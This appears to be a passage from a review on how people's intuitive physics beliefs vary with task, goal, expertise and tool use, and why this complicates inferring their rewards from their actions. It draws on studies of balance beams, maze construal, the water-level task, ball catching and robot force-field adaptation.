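The model attributes 36% of answers to this sequence, 56% to a shorter one that skips the weight step, and 8% to guessing. Within a sequence, people move on to simulation when the rules don't give an answer.

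Someone using the longer sequence can seem to hold different beliefs about different beams. Suppose a beam has three blocks on the left, one unit from the pivot, and two on the right, two units from it. The torques are 3 and 4, so the right side goes down. But a person who notices that the left side is heavier will expect it to go down, as if distance didn't matter. When both sides have equal weights at different distances, the same person simulates the beam and takes distance into account. If they put a hand under the left side of the first beam to keep it level, an observer who assumes they simulated it will conclude that they didn't mind the beam tipping.

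The combined model predicted people's answers better than rules alone, and much better than simulation alone, which did worst of all the models. It predicted answers better than simulation alone for 85 of the 98 individuals (statistically reliable for only 42) and better than a single rule for 73 (reliable for only 26). Without refitting, it predicted fairly well which beams 27 new people would find difficult when several of the complications appeared together (r = 0.79).

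A further experiment with 21 people tested whether accuracy rises with the difference in torque, a pattern that is hard to predict from rules. Someone who only compares weights should do no better when the difference is large, but a noisy simulation is more likely to give the right answer. People's accuracy did rise with the difference, as the combined model predicted.

To explain why people use one sequence and not another, Smith and colleagues give each one a value:

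value = R × P(correct) − cost

R is the benefit of a right answer and P(correct) is the chance of getting one. The expected effort is the sum of each step's effort multiplied by the chance that the person reaches that step. An easy rule that often works can therefore be worth more than an accurate simulation that takes more effort.

Nobody can directly measure how much effort simulation and the rules take, so the researchers tried a range of values. If simulation takes almost no effort, the weight rule isn't worth using, because it only adds errors. If simulation takes too much effort, people might as well guess. When the researchers set the effort of simulation at around 12% to 18% of the value of a right answer, and the effort of the rules much lower, the best mixture was close to the one people used. People's choices are consistent with a sensible trade-off, but the researchers could choose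 the effort values after seeing the data.

A better test is to change how well a rule works. In their last experiment, 48 people first judged a set of training beams. The weight rule was usually right for half the people and usually wrong for the other half. People adapted their mix of strategies to the beams they saw. An observer could cause the same kind of shift by accident. If the calibration tasks all suit a simple rule, a person may learn to rely on that rule during calibration and then abandon it in the target task.

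### Giving up on a long simulation

Other researchers think people switch to shortcuts because some events take too long to simulate. There is some evidence that imagining motion takes time. Davis and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Schwartz and Black, in which people judged whether a knob on one gear would meet a groove on another. A realistic drawing encouraged people to imagine the gears turning, which took longer when the gears had further to turn. A schematic drawing encouraged them to compare distances along the rims, which took about the same time however far the gears had to turn.

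*A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (Li, Ma et al., 2025) proposes that people switch from simulation to a shortcut when the simulation gets too long. In its experiment, 42 students looked at pictures of cups containing marbles and estimated how far each cup would have to tilt before a marble fell out. The pictures covered 54 combinations of cup shape, marble shape, marble size and filling height. Students tended to overestimate small angles and underestimate large ones. A noisy simulation reproduced the overestimates but not the underestimates.

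The researchers' model uses this rule, where T is the time the simulation would take and θ is a boundary that they fit to the data:

- If T ≤ θ, the answer is the average of 30 noisy simulations.
- If T > θ, the answer is a weighted sum of the four features that varied between pictures.

The weights were chosen to fit the correct angles, not the students' answers, so the weighted sum represents a shortcut that someone might learn from experience. The shortcut reproduced the underestimates at large angles, and a model that switched between the shortcut and simulation matched the students' answers better overall.

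But the researchers assume that people imagine the cup turning at a constant speed, which makes T proportional to the angle. So we can't tell from the data whether people switch because the simulation takes too long or because the answer is large. A person who expects most cups to pour at a middling angle would also overestimate small angles and underestimate large ones, without switching. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people less time with the same cups.

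It isn't clear whether time pressure would push people toward shortcuts or toward simulation. Li and colleagues treat simulation as slow and deliberate, and shortcuts as fast. They cite a 2001 paper by Kozhevnikov and Hegarty as evidence that people use impetus heuristics when they answer quickly. Smith and colleagues cite the same paper for the view that simulation provides the immediate answer and explicit reasoning can override it later.

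People may also combine shortcuts and simulation within a single prediction. Sosa, Gershman and Ullman (2025) propose a model of this kind in *Blending simulation and abstraction for physical reasoning*. For example, someone might jump straight to the point where a ball will hit a wall, then simulate the bounce in detail. An observer who fitted one method to the whole path would describe only part of the prediction correctly.

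### How a small change in the task can change the belief

The pendulum paper suggests that people relied on rough rules when drawing because they thought a rough answer was good enough. Under the value formula, the precision a task requires could determine which method a person uses.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A ball rolls off a one-metre-high table at 31 centimetres per second and lands 14 centimetres out from the edge. Someone wants to catch it in a tub. They can use the straight-down shortcut and centre the tub directly below the edge, or simulate the fall and centre it 14 centimetres out. Either way, their placement has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. Catching the ball adds 1 to their reward, using the shortcut subtracts 0.01 and simulating subtracts 0.15.

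| Width of tub | Value of the shortcut | Value of simulation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40 cm** | 0.88 − 0.01 = 0.87 | 1.00 − 0.15 = 0.85 | Shortcut |
| **38 cm** | 0.84 − 0.01 = 0.83 | 1.00 − 0.15 = 0.85 | Simulation |

Making the tub 2 centimetres narrower moves the person's placement by 14 centimetres. In the release formula, k jumps from 0 to 1, although the person has learned nothing new about falling balls. Raising the reward for catching the ball from 1 to 1.25 makes simulation the better choice for the wider tub too. If time pressure raises the penalty for simulating from 0.15 to 0.17, the person goes back to the shortcut for the narrower tub.

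An observer who calibrates with the 40-centimetre tub will estimate k = 0. Suppose the person then uses a cup 10 centimetres wide and puts it 14 centimetres out, exactly where the ball will land. The observer will think the person expected the ball to fall 9 centimetres outside the rim, and will conclude that the person wanted it to miss.

A person who always simulates would put both tubs in about the same place. Seeing the ball less clearly could shift their expectations, but only gradually. With the prior and noise from the collision example, 10% more noise would move the tub by about 2 millimetres.

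A jump may be hard to see in averages. If the person chooses between methods partly at random, as in the balance-beam model, they will gradually simulate more often as the tub narrows. Their average placement will then move smoothly from 0 to 14 centimetres, much as it might if only the noise were changing. The individual placements would still form two clusters, with the average falling between them. Here the clusters are far enough apart to see, but they would merge if the shortcut were wrong by only 5 centimetres.

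Yes-or-no answers can make people seem to switch methods when they haven't. Someone who says a tower will fall whenever they think the probability is above 50% can change their answer when their estimate moves from 49% to 51%, even if they simulate the tower the same way both times. To find out whether the method has changed, researchers need graded responses, such as where a person puts a tub. The balance-beam and marble experiments didn't vary the stakes or the required precision in small steps, so the sudden jump in belief is still a prediction.

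## Does the goal decide what goes into the model?

When people predict where a ball will land, they sometimes ignore a cannonball that might hit it unless the question mentions the cannonball. A person's goal may similarly affect which parts of the physical world they consider when planning. For example, someone crossing a living room has to think about the sofa if it is in their way to the window, but can ignore it if they are heading for the door. If goals do have this effect, an observer can't estimate a person's beliefs about dynamics without considering their reward.

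### Choosing what to represent

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, use the term "construal" for the simplified version of a situation that a person plans with. Their theory, value-guided construal, is that people include an object only if it improves their plan by more than the effort of thinking about it.

The theory treats a task as a collection of separate effects, such as walking into a sofa and stopping. Each effect is a function φᵢ(s'|s,a) that gives every possible next state a number between 0 and 1. A construal c is a subset of these effects, and the person plans with the dynamics that result from multiplying them together:

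P_c(s'|s,a) ∝ Π φᵢ(s'|s,a), for the effects i in c

Someone whose construal leaves out the sofa plans as if they could walk through it. If π_c is the best plan under these simplified dynamics, the value of the construal is:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

VOR stands for value of representation. U(π_c) is how well the plan works in the real room, which still contains the sofa. C(c) is the mental effort, which Ho and colleagues set equal to the number of effects in c.

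For example, imagine an open grid on which each step costs one point. Three squares east of the start is a wall three squares long, running north to south, with its middle square directly in the way. Goal A is six squares east of the start, and the shortest route round the wall takes 10 steps. Goal B is six squares north, well clear of the wall. A person who leaves out the wall and heads for A walks into it and stays there, because their plan never tells them to turn. With the 1% discount per step that Ho and colleagues use, being stuck forever is worth −100. Ignoring the discount for the short routes, the values are:

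| Goal | Wall left out | Wall included |
|---|---|---|
| **A, behind the wall** | −100 | −10 − 1 = −11 |
| **B, to the north** | −6 | −6 − 1 = −7 |

The person should include the wall when going to A and leave it out when going to B, even though they know just as much about it in both cases.

### Evidence from mazes

To test the theory, Ho and colleagues had people move a blue circle through mazes. Each maze had a fixed cross of black walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles, all in plain view. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle as it was highlighted. The 161 people who completed 12 mazes reported being more aware of obstacles that, under the theory, were worth including in their model of the maze. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the theory's predictions. The result was similar when the obstacles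 vanished after the first step, which forced people to plan the whole route in advance.

Awareness ratings depend on people's impressions of their own thinking, so the researchers also tested memory. They designed four mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still affected which route was best. Afterwards, 78 people saw pairs of obstacles and were asked which one had been in the maze. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.9 for each standard deviation increase in the theory's predictions.

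People might remember an obstacle because they looked at it or passed it, rather than because they used it to plan. One control group therefore looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot to appear. Another followed breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. After the researchers accounted for what both groups remembered, the theory's predictions were still associated with a roughly 1.8-fold increase in the odds of remembering an obstacle.

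The theory did well against ten other predictors, including an obstacle's distance from the start and how often a standard search program ran into it. But in the original mazes, an obstacle's distance from the route predicted people's awareness of it better than the theory did.

The layout of a maze also affects which obstacles people are aware of. Da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed the maze data and ran a new experiment. People who were aware of an obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, even those that made no difference to the route. This effect varied considerably between people, so an observer who knows the goal and the maze still can't work out exactly which obstacles a particular person has in mind.

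These experiments provide only indirect evidence that changing the goal changes the construal, because Ho and colleagues changed the obstacles along with the goal. A more direct test would be to move the goal within the same maze and check whether people's memory of a particular wall changes.

### Building the model along the way

Value-guided construal doesn't explain how people find a good construal. Seven obstacles have 128 subsets. To score them all exactly, a person would have to make a plan for each subset and test it in the full maze, which is more work than planning with all seven obstacles from the start. Ho and colleagues don't claim that people do this. They test only whether people's construals look like the best ones.

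Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a cheaper process. A person starts with almost nothing in mind except the moving object and the goal, then repeats four steps:

1. Simulate: imagine the next step, using only the objects already in mind.
2. Look ahead: check the real scene for anything in the way of the imagined path.
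3. Encode: add that object to the construal and, in a maze, plan a new route.
4. Forget: drop some of the objects, especially those that haven't mattered for a while.

In the example above, someone heading for A imagines walking straight east, notices the wall and plans a way round it. Someone heading for B imagines walking north and never needs to think about the wall. The just-in-time model and value-guided construal therefore make the same predictions for both goals.

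Chen and colleagues compared the two models on Ho's data and on a new task, in which people predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of obstacles. They then tested people's memory of where the obstacles had been. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's responses:

| What people did | Just-in-time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| **Recalled obstacles in a maze** | 0.95 | 0.93 |
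| **Uncovered hidden obstacles, original mazes** | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| **Uncovered hidden obstacles, newer mazes** | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| **Recalled obstacles in a ball's way** | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| **Recalled obstacles in scenes chosen to separate the models** | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The difference for maze recall is too small to favour either model, especially as their predictions correlated at 0.95. The gap is much larger for the task in which people moved the mouse over a maze to uncover hidden obstacles before setting off. But this task may particularly suit the just-in-time model, because people couldn't tell which obstacles mattered until they had uncovered them, so they had to build up their picture of the maze piece by piece.

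The scenes in the last row are the strongest evidence. Fifty people predicted which of five buckets a ball would fall into. Some scenes had an obstacle that the ball was certain to hit but that didn't change which bucket it landed in. Value-guided construal predicts that people leave this obstacle out of their mental model because it doesn't affect the answer, while the just-in-time model predicts that they include it because the imagined ball runs into it. In other scenes, the ball would hit an obstacle only about half the time, but hitting it changed the bucket. Here value-guided construal predicts that people remember the obstacle well, and the just-in-time model predicts that they remember it only moderately well. People's memory followed the pattern the just-in-time model predicted, and the researchers hadn't refitted either model to the new scenes.

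Two further experiments, with 100 people each, make it less likely that people simply remember what they look at. In one, people remembered solid obstacles better than obstacles that the ball passed through as if they were painted on the background. The other included a teleporter, which moved the ball from an entrance to an exit. Swapping the entrance and exit changed the ball's path but hardly changed the picture. People recalled the obstacles that the ball would hit 69% of the time, but their memory of those it would miss was no better than chance.

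The models also disagree about obstacles that block only one of several good routes. Suppose goal C is six squares east and six squares north of the start, and the person considers going either east then north or north then east. Both routes take 12 steps, but the wall blocks the one that starts east. Under value-guided construal, a person who leaves out the wall picks the blocked route half the time, for an average value of −56. Including the wall guarantees the open route and is worth −13, so they should always include it. Under the just-in-time model, they include it only if they happen to imagine going east first.

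The two models differ in how much the goal matters. If people had to predict exactly where the ball would land, and not only which bucket, then under value-guided construal they should start to include obstacles that move the ball within a bucket. Under the just-in-time model, they would include the same obstacles for both questions, because the imagined ball takes the same path. In a maze, the goal matters under both models, because it determines which routes a person imagines.

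Chen and colleagues used still scenes with one moving object and only a few relevant obstacles. They suggest that in familiar places, such as a person's home town, people may know which landmarks to think about before they start to simulate.

### Simpler shapes

People can also include an object in their model but simplify its shape. *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a 2023 study by Yichen Li and others, in which 178 people watched one shape move towards a stationary one. The stationary shape disappeared, and people pressed a key when they thought the two had met. They pressed about 31 milliseconds earlier when the moving shape was heading into a hollow than when it was heading for a bulge, as if they had partly filled in the hollow.

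The researchers suggest that people use a coarse shape to predict an object's motion and a detailed shape to recognise it. If so, a person could picture the same cup with different outlines depending on whether they wanted to catch it or identify it. But the 2023 study found that 50 people were worse at noticing a small piece added inside a hollow than one added to a bulge. That task involved no motion, so people may use coarse shapes for other purposes too.

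Gizdov and colleagues also trained computer vision models to mark which parts of an image belong to an object. The models' outlines went from too coarse to too fine during training, and came closest to people's judgments partway through. An earlier paper from the group, *Towards aligned body representations in vision models* (2026), found that smaller models filled in hollows more than larger ones did. Both results fit the idea that limited mental resources lead people to use coarse shapes. But smoothing the true outlines matched people's collision timing equally well, so the vision models aren't strong evidence about how people arrive at these shapes.

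This effect is probably minor for reward inference. An object moving at 20 centimetres per second travels about 6 millimetres in 31 milliseconds, so the effect would matter mainly for precise tasks, such as steering a part into a slot.

### The reward changes the dynamics

Leaving out a whole object can matter much more. The usual formula for an action's score treats the dynamics belief B and the reward R as separate. If people choose construals by their value, the reward helps determine the belief. Let c(R) be the construal with the highest value when the reward is R:

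c(R) = the subset c that maximises U_R(π_c) − C(c)

The person's effective dynamics, meaning those they plan with, are then:

T_R(s'|s,a) = P_c(R)(s'|s,a)

T_R replaces B in the formula, so the reward now affects an action's score both by determining how much the person values each outcome and by influencing which outcomes they expect. In the just-in-time model, T_R also depends on which route the person happens to imagine, so the same reward can lead to different dynamics on different attempts.

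A calibration task therefore measures T_R only for its own reward. Suppose an observer calibrates on goal B. The person walks north and can't recall the wall in a memory test afterwards, so the observer concludes that the wall isn't part of their dynamics belief. Later the person heads for A, which the observer doesn't know is the goal, and walks round the wall. Since the observer thinks the person expects to walk straight through the wall, the detour looks as if the person wanted to visit the squares along it. The person knew about the wall all along, and the calibration failed to transfer only because their goal changed.

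Without the memory test, the observer would have learned nothing about the wall, because people walk straight to B whether or not they think about it. Even within one trip, a person may think about one object and leave out another of the same kind. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates this in a simple driving game, where driving onto ice makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time. The simulated drivers have a tendency to ignore ice, which competes with the value of including it in their model. In one scene, a driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses the first patch but steers round the second. An observer estimating how slippery this driver thinks ice is would get conflicting answers from the two patches.

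Banerjee and colleagues then tried to infer such tendencies from the behaviour of 1,000 simulated drivers, whose rewards they knew. They could accurately estimate the tendency to ignore traffic cones, but had more trouble with parked cars. The penalty is 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, so drivers have a strong reason to think about parked cars even if they tend to ignore them. This suggests that a calibration task with high stakes may hide what a person overlooks when less is at stake. They haven't yet tested this method on human drivers.

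### Left out or unknown?

A person's plan may ignore an object because they left it out of their model or because they don't know about it. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses mazes in which some solid-looking blocks have light blue notches that people can walk through. A simulated person prefers a pink goal to a yellow one but treats every block as solid. In two of three mazes, the pink goal is behind blocks, so the person goes to the yellow one. An observer who assumes that the person plans with the true dynamics concludes that they prefer yellow. An observer who infers the reward and the construal together correctly concludes that the person prefers pink, because they choose it in the one maze where they can reach it without a notch.

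Rane and colleagues describe this person both as not understanding the notches and as not paying attention to them. These are the same in the formal model, because the person plans with the same dynamics in either case. But they lead to different predictions when the reward changes.

Suppose that reaching the pink goal is worth half a point more than reaching the yellow one, after accounting for the effort of walking, and that thinking about the notches subtracts one point. Under value-guided construal, someone who knows about the notches will still leave them out of their model and go to the yellow goal. If the pink goal becomes worth 10 points more, they should include the notches and walk through. Someone who doesn't know about the notches will keep going to the yellow goal. The observer should look at the first attempt after the change, because a bigger reward also gives people a reason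 to test the blocks and discover the notches.

Records of what a person has seen can also help. In the task with hidden obstacles, a person who never uncovered an obstacle couldn't have known where it was. Someone who uncovered it and then planned without it had either left it out or forgotten it. Poor recall alone doesn't show that a person lacked the knowledge, since people in Ho's experiments failed to remember obstacles that had been in plain view.

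The observer could also ask whether people can walk through the light blue squares. A person who left the squares out of their model should say yes, and a person who doesn't know about them will say no or guess. But the question may make the person think about the notches, so the observer should ask it only after watching them choose a route.

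## Does expertise give people one correct model?

If learning gives experts one correct belief about dynamics that they use in every task, an observer can interpret whatever they do using the true dynamics T. This requires expertise to make people's beliefs both more accurate and the same across contexts. Physicists become experts by studying laws, while waiters and ball players become experts by handling one kind of object for years, and these two kinds of training may affect beliefs differently.

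### Physics teachers and rolling wheels

If a solid disk and a hoop roll down a ramp together, the disk reaches the bottom first. Both have to start spinning as well as moving forward, and spinning takes up more of the energy when the mass lies far from the centre. A wheel of mass m and radius r accelerates at

a = g·sin θ / (1 + I/(m·r²))

θ is the slope of the ramp, and I is the moment of inertia, which is larger when more of the mass lies far from the axle. The ratio I/(m·r²) is ½ for any solid disk and 1 for any thin hoop, so neither weight nor size affects how fast they roll down. On a two-metre ramp with a slope of 10 degrees, the disk takes about 1.88 seconds and the hoop about 2.17.

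In *Understanding wheel dynamics*, Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan (1990) showed people pairs of wheels that differed in radius, mass or the distribution of mass, and asked which would reach the bottom of a ramp first. Undergraduates were unsure about radius and mass, but generally agreed that the distribution of mass made no difference. They made serious errors about wheels both when solving problems and when watching motion.

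Twenty high school physics teachers did no better when they had to rely on their immediate intuitions, although they could solve the problems given time and something to write with. Proffitt and Kaiser also describe informal tests in which university physics professors had to answer quickly without writing down equations. Their answers differed little from those of untrained people. Proffitt and Kaiser conclude that physicists learn to reason formally without restructuring their common sense, so they can follow the mathematics of a wheel even if they can't see why it rolls as it does.

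Training therefore made the teachers more accurate on written tests but less consistent. Suppose an observer watches someone choose a wheel for a race down the ramp and wants to know whether they are trying to win. If a written test shows that an undergraduate thinks the distribution of mass is irrelevant, the observer correctly infers nothing about the undergraduate's goal from the choice. But if a teacher passes the test and then picks the slower hoop in a hurry, the teacher will seem to want to lose.

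Wheels are hard to reason about because their motion depends on more than the position of the centre of mass. Training seems to help more with simpler problems. In the curved-tube studies, people with no formal physics education made more errors than average, though people who choose to study physics may have started with better intuitions. Even on simple problems, training doesn't always remove the errors. In a 1991 study by Sequeira and Leite, cited in Vicovaro's review *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, some fourth-year physics students still had misconceptions about how things fall.

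### What experts expect at a glance

Kozhevnikov and Hegarty (2001) looked for the impetus belief in a response that leaves no time for reasoning. When a moving object vanishes, people tend to remember it as having travelled slightly further than it did, an error psychologists call representational momentum. The size of the error suggests how the person expected the object to move. When objects moved upwards, the error was larger for small ones, as if people expected lighter things to rise more easily.

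That fits an impetus belief but not Newton's laws. Without air, two balls thrown upwards at the same speed rise equally high, whatever their size. With air, the larger of two balls made of the same material slows down less. People made the same error whether or not they knew the relevant physics. Kozhevnikov and Hegarty concluded that impetus is a default heuristic, which people use when they have to respond quickly, even if they would explain the motion in Newtonian terms.

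Freyd and Jones (1994) found something similar with a ball leaving a spiral tube. People's memory of its position shifted further forward when it kept curving than when it went straight, again whether or not they knew the physics. *Evidence for Inferential Isolation*, a set of teaching notes, cites both studies as evidence that people have expectations about motion that are independent of their judgments. If so, these expectations may have little influence on a plan that someone has time to think about. Both studies measured where people remembered an object and did not test what they would do to catch it.

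The pendulum study by Smith and colleagues suggests the opposite, that explicit answers are less accurate, because people's catches were better than their drawings. The two results conflict only if catching counts as a quick response. The students in San Diego could see in advance where the computer would cut the cord, so they had time to work out where the ball would land. In the releasing task, they had to wait between 1.2 and 3.6 seconds before they could click. Most of the students were probably not physics experts either, so their explicit knowledge may have been poor. An observer therefore can't assume that implicit responses are more accurate than explicit ones, or the reverse.

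### Carrying beer without spilling it

The best-known evidence on practice comes from the water-level task, which the psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder devised. People see a drawing of a tilted glass and draw a line for the water's surface. Still water is always level, but up to 40% of adults draw the line more than 5 degrees off horizontal.

Hecht and Proffitt (1995), in *The Price of Expertise*, gave the task to six groups of 20 people in Munich. The waitresses worked at Oktoberfest, where they carried up to five one-litre mugs in each hand through crowded halls. They and the bartenders all had at least five years' experience. The glass in the drawing tilted by 50 degrees, and an answer within 5 degrees of horizontal counted as correct:

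| Group | Correct answers out of 20 | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| **Waitresses** | 5 | 21.5° |
| **Housewives** | 6 | 11.5° |
| **Bartenders** | 8 | 12° |
| **Bus drivers** | 15 | 1° |
| **Female students** | 13 | 2.75° |
| **Male students** | 16 | 2.25° |

The people who handled liquids for a living did worse than the others, and waitresses with more years in the job made larger errors. Some of the bartenders and waitresses didn't believe the correct answer until the experimenter demonstrated it.

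Hecht and Proffitt propose that people who must not spill a drink watch the gap between the liquid and the rim, and so come to judge the surface relative to the glass rather than the ground. A tilted frame of reference pulls people's sense of horizontal towards its tilt, so they draw the surface leaning with the glass. Of the 57 wrong answers, 53 leaned that way.

Vasta and colleagues (1997), in *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited*, found the opposite. In their North American sample, bartenders, waiters and waitresses were more accurate on two versions of the task than salespeople and clerical workers, whom the researchers had matched more closely to them for age, education and gender. In Munich, the waitresses were on average about 11 years younger than the housewives, and their mean errors didn't differ significantly. The clearest evidence there that experience hurt came from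 comparing 20 bartenders with 20 bus drivers.

Both studies were small, so Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026), in *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, repeated the Munich experiment with 407 people in Germany. They published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, and revised the materials after feedback from the original researchers. After exclusions, these were the results:

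| Group | Number of people | Correct about the water | Correct about a falling canister |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Servers** | 146 | 65% | 34% |
| **Bartenders** | 54 | 43% | 23% |
| **Students** | 153 | 54% | 42% |
| **Bus drivers** | 17 | 29% | 41% |

Overall, 59% of the experienced workers and 51% of the others were right about the water, and their average errors were almost the same, at 9.2 and 9.5 degrees. The difference was not statistically significant. If a difference that small is real, the original study had less than a one in three chance of detecting it. Limiting the experienced group to people with at least five years in the job, as in 1995, did not meaningfully change the results.

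The bus drivers' results show how unreliable such small groups can be. In 1995, 75% of them answered correctly, which made the bartenders' results seem poor, but in 2026 only 29% did. Most of the new comparison group were students, who usually do well on this task, so the comparison should if anything have favoured the original finding. Practice with liquids probably neither improves nor worsens people's answers much.

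The frame of reference can affect people's answers even if their job doesn't. In *Understanding the surface orientation of liquids* (1991), McAfee and Proffitt showed that encouraging people to think about the water relative to its container led a majority to answer wrongly. But people do about as badly when they watch a video of the water as when they draw it, so an observer could calibrate with either, but should be careful about how the question describes the glass.

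The last column shows results for a task in which people drew the path of a canister falling from an aeroplane. Tenney and colleagues included it because any harm that handling liquids does to people's answers should be limited to problems about liquids. The experienced workers got 31% correct, compared with 42% for the others, but this gap may reflect other differences between the groups, such as age and education. Even the servers, who did best on the water task, mostly drew the canister's path incorrectly.

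None of these studies tested the workers pouring or carrying anything, so they can't show whether practice makes someone's beliefs consistent between drawing and action. An inconsistency could matter a lot. Water in a glass eight centimetres wide, filled to four centimetres below the rim, starts to pour out at a tilt of 45 degrees. Someone who expected the surface to lean 13 degrees with the glass would expect it to start at 58 degrees. An observer who inferred that person's beliefs from their drawing and then saw them tilt the glass to 50 degrees would think the spill was an accident, when the person may have meant to pour.

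### Catchers who can't describe a catch

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) compared skill and description more directly, by asking people how they catch a ball. To catch a high ball, people run so that the angle at which they look up at it keeps rising, but more and more slowly. For a ball that is coming straight towards a fielder who is already in the right place, ignoring air resistance, the angle α follows

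tan α = g·t / (2v)

where t is the time since the ball left the bat, v is its horizontal speed and both bat and eyes are at the same height. At 10 metres per second, the angle is about 26 degrees after one second, 44 after two and 56 after three. If the fielder is standing too far back, the angle starts to fall before the ball arrives, which tells them to run forward.

Most people couldn't say how the angle changes. Many failed to recognise the right description just after making a catch, and some confidently chose descriptions of changes that would have guaranteed a miss. An observer who calibrated on these descriptions would badly misjudge what a fielder was trying to do.

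A catch may also reveal less about the fielder's dynamics belief than it seems to. A fielder who keeps the angle rising in this way will reach the landing place without having to predict where it is. If an observer fits Newton's equations to the catches and then asks the fielder to put a bucket where a ball will land, the fielder may not be able to predict the spot accurately. The observer has mistaken a good policy π(a|s), learned by practicing one task, for a general belief about how balls fly.

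### What happens to the old belief?

Psychologists have proposed three accounts of what happens when someone learns a correct law that conflicts with their intuition. The law may replace the intuition. The intuition may stay active, so that the person has to suppress it. Or the two may coexist, with the situation determining which one the person uses.

Suppose a walker who used to think that a carried ball falls straight down takes a physics course. Afterwards they explain correctly in writing that the ball will keep moving forward, so the observer sets k to 1 in the release formula. The observer then watches them drop a ball at an unmarked target. The accounts predict different results:

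| Account | Drops the ball in a hurry | Drops the ball with time to think |
|---|---|---|
| **Replacement** | k = 1 | k = 1 |
| **Suppression** | Often k = 0 | k = 1 |
| **Coexistence** | Whichever belief the task brings to mind | The same, however long they take |

Whenever the walker goes back to k = 0, the observer places the goal 68 centimetres too far ahead.

Science education doesn't seem to completely replace people's intuitive theories with scientific ones. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012) asked adults with years of science education to judge as quickly as they could whether statements were true. People were slower and less accurate when intuition and science conflict, as they do on whether the Earth goes round the sun, than when they agree, as they do that the moon goes round the Earth. This held in all ten subject areas tested, including mechanics. If the scientific theory had completely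 replaced the intuitive one, the conflict shouldn't have slowed people down, unless those statements were harder for some other reason.

The delay doesn't show whether the old belief is suppressed or coexists with the new one, because holding back a belief and choosing between two could both take time. The physics teachers' results don't show this either, since the experimenters took away their time and their writing materials together. A 1984 study by Myer and Hensley, which Hecht and Proffitt cite, gives some support to coexistence. About a third of the people who explicitly knew that water stays level still drew a sloping surface. If they could take as long as they liked, as people could in Munich, suppression doesn't easily explain their mistake. But some of them may have known the rule and not realised that it applied to the drawing.

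A better test would have the same experts solve a problem in writing and act on it, doing each with and without a time limit. If extra time removes the errors in both formats, the observer can use response times to judge which belief an expert is likely to be using. If experts still act on the old belief without a time limit, the observer will have to calibrate on their actions, even if their written answers are good.

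## Do learned control models carry over to new tools and settings?

Transfer is hard to study in experts because nobody knows exactly what a waitress or a fielder has learned, or when. Motor learning researchers avoid this problem by teaching people unfamiliar dynamics in the laboratory, then changing the tool or the setting and measuring how much of the new belief remains. These experiments are the closest laboratory test of calibration transfer. They also bear on Reddy and colleagues' argument that someone who has practised with a system will hold a stable belief about it.

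### A robot that pushes the hand

In the standard experiment, a person holds the handle of a robot arm and moves it to a target while the robot pushes the hand sideways. The push is proportional to the hand's speed, so the person can't feel it until they move. *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert, 2021) used a push of 15 newtons for each metre per second. A hand moving forward at 0.4 metres per second would get a 6-newton push, about the weight of a 600-gram object.

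When a robot pushes on a person's hand as they reach for a target, the hand's path bends at first but becomes almost straight again with practice. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994) then suddenly switched the force off, and people's hands veered the other way, along paths that were roughly mirror images of their first attempts. This after-effect suggests that people had learned to predict the force and push back against it. If they had only stiffened their arms, their hands would have gone straight. An observer who knew that the robot was off, and assumed that the person knew it too, would wrongly conclude that the person was aiming to one side of the target.

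Heald and colleagues measured the expectation more directly. On some trials, the robot held the hand to a straight line between two virtual walls and recorded how hard the person pushed against them. Someone who expects a 6-newton push to the left will push to the right with about 6 newtons. The walls keep the hand on course, so the person sees no error from which they could learn that the force is gone.

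### Letting go of the handle

People who let go of the robot after training and reach through free air show a small after-effect for about the first eight movements. It is smaller than in people who keep holding the robot while it applies no force. But when both groups go back to the pushing robot, those who let go have kept what they learned, while those who held on have lost much of it. Letting go seems to stop people from using the new belief, but not to erase it.

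In *Reach adaptation* (Kluzik, Diedrichsen and colleagues, 2008), participants kept the same grip on the handle but watched as it came off the robot. The after-effect was 40% as large as when the robot's force disappeared without warning. In people who had trained with a force that built up gradually, it was 60%.

A likely reason is that when a person's hand goes off course, they may have misjudged either the tool or their own arm. A sudden strong push is easy to attribute to the robot, but a push that grows slowly causes only small errors, which could just as well come from the arm. If people attribute those errors to their arm, the correction they learn would still apply when they change tools.

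Partial transfer complicates reward inference. Suppose that, after training, a person's hand veers 3 centimetres to the right when the robot switches off unannounced, but only 1.2 centimetres when they have seen the handle come off. An observer who assumes that the person's whole belief carries over will expect 3 centimetres in the second case and conclude that the person was aiming 1.8 centimetres to the left of the target. An observer who assumes that none of it carries over will conclude that the person was aiming 1.2 centimetres to the right.

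### Several stored models at once

Heald and colleagues propose that people store several models of how things respond and continually infer which one applies, a process they call contextual inference. Their "contexts" can differ in physics as well as appearance, so it is simpler to speak of stored models.

For example, suppose someone has two stored models of a robot handle. The "pushing" model expects a force of 6 newtons and the "quiet" model expects none. One trial then goes like this, with invented numbers:

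1. **Before moving, the person works out which model is likely to apply.** Recent trials suggest a 50% chance of each. The handle is red, as it was on 80% of past trials with a push and 20% of those without. The probability of a push is therefore (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.
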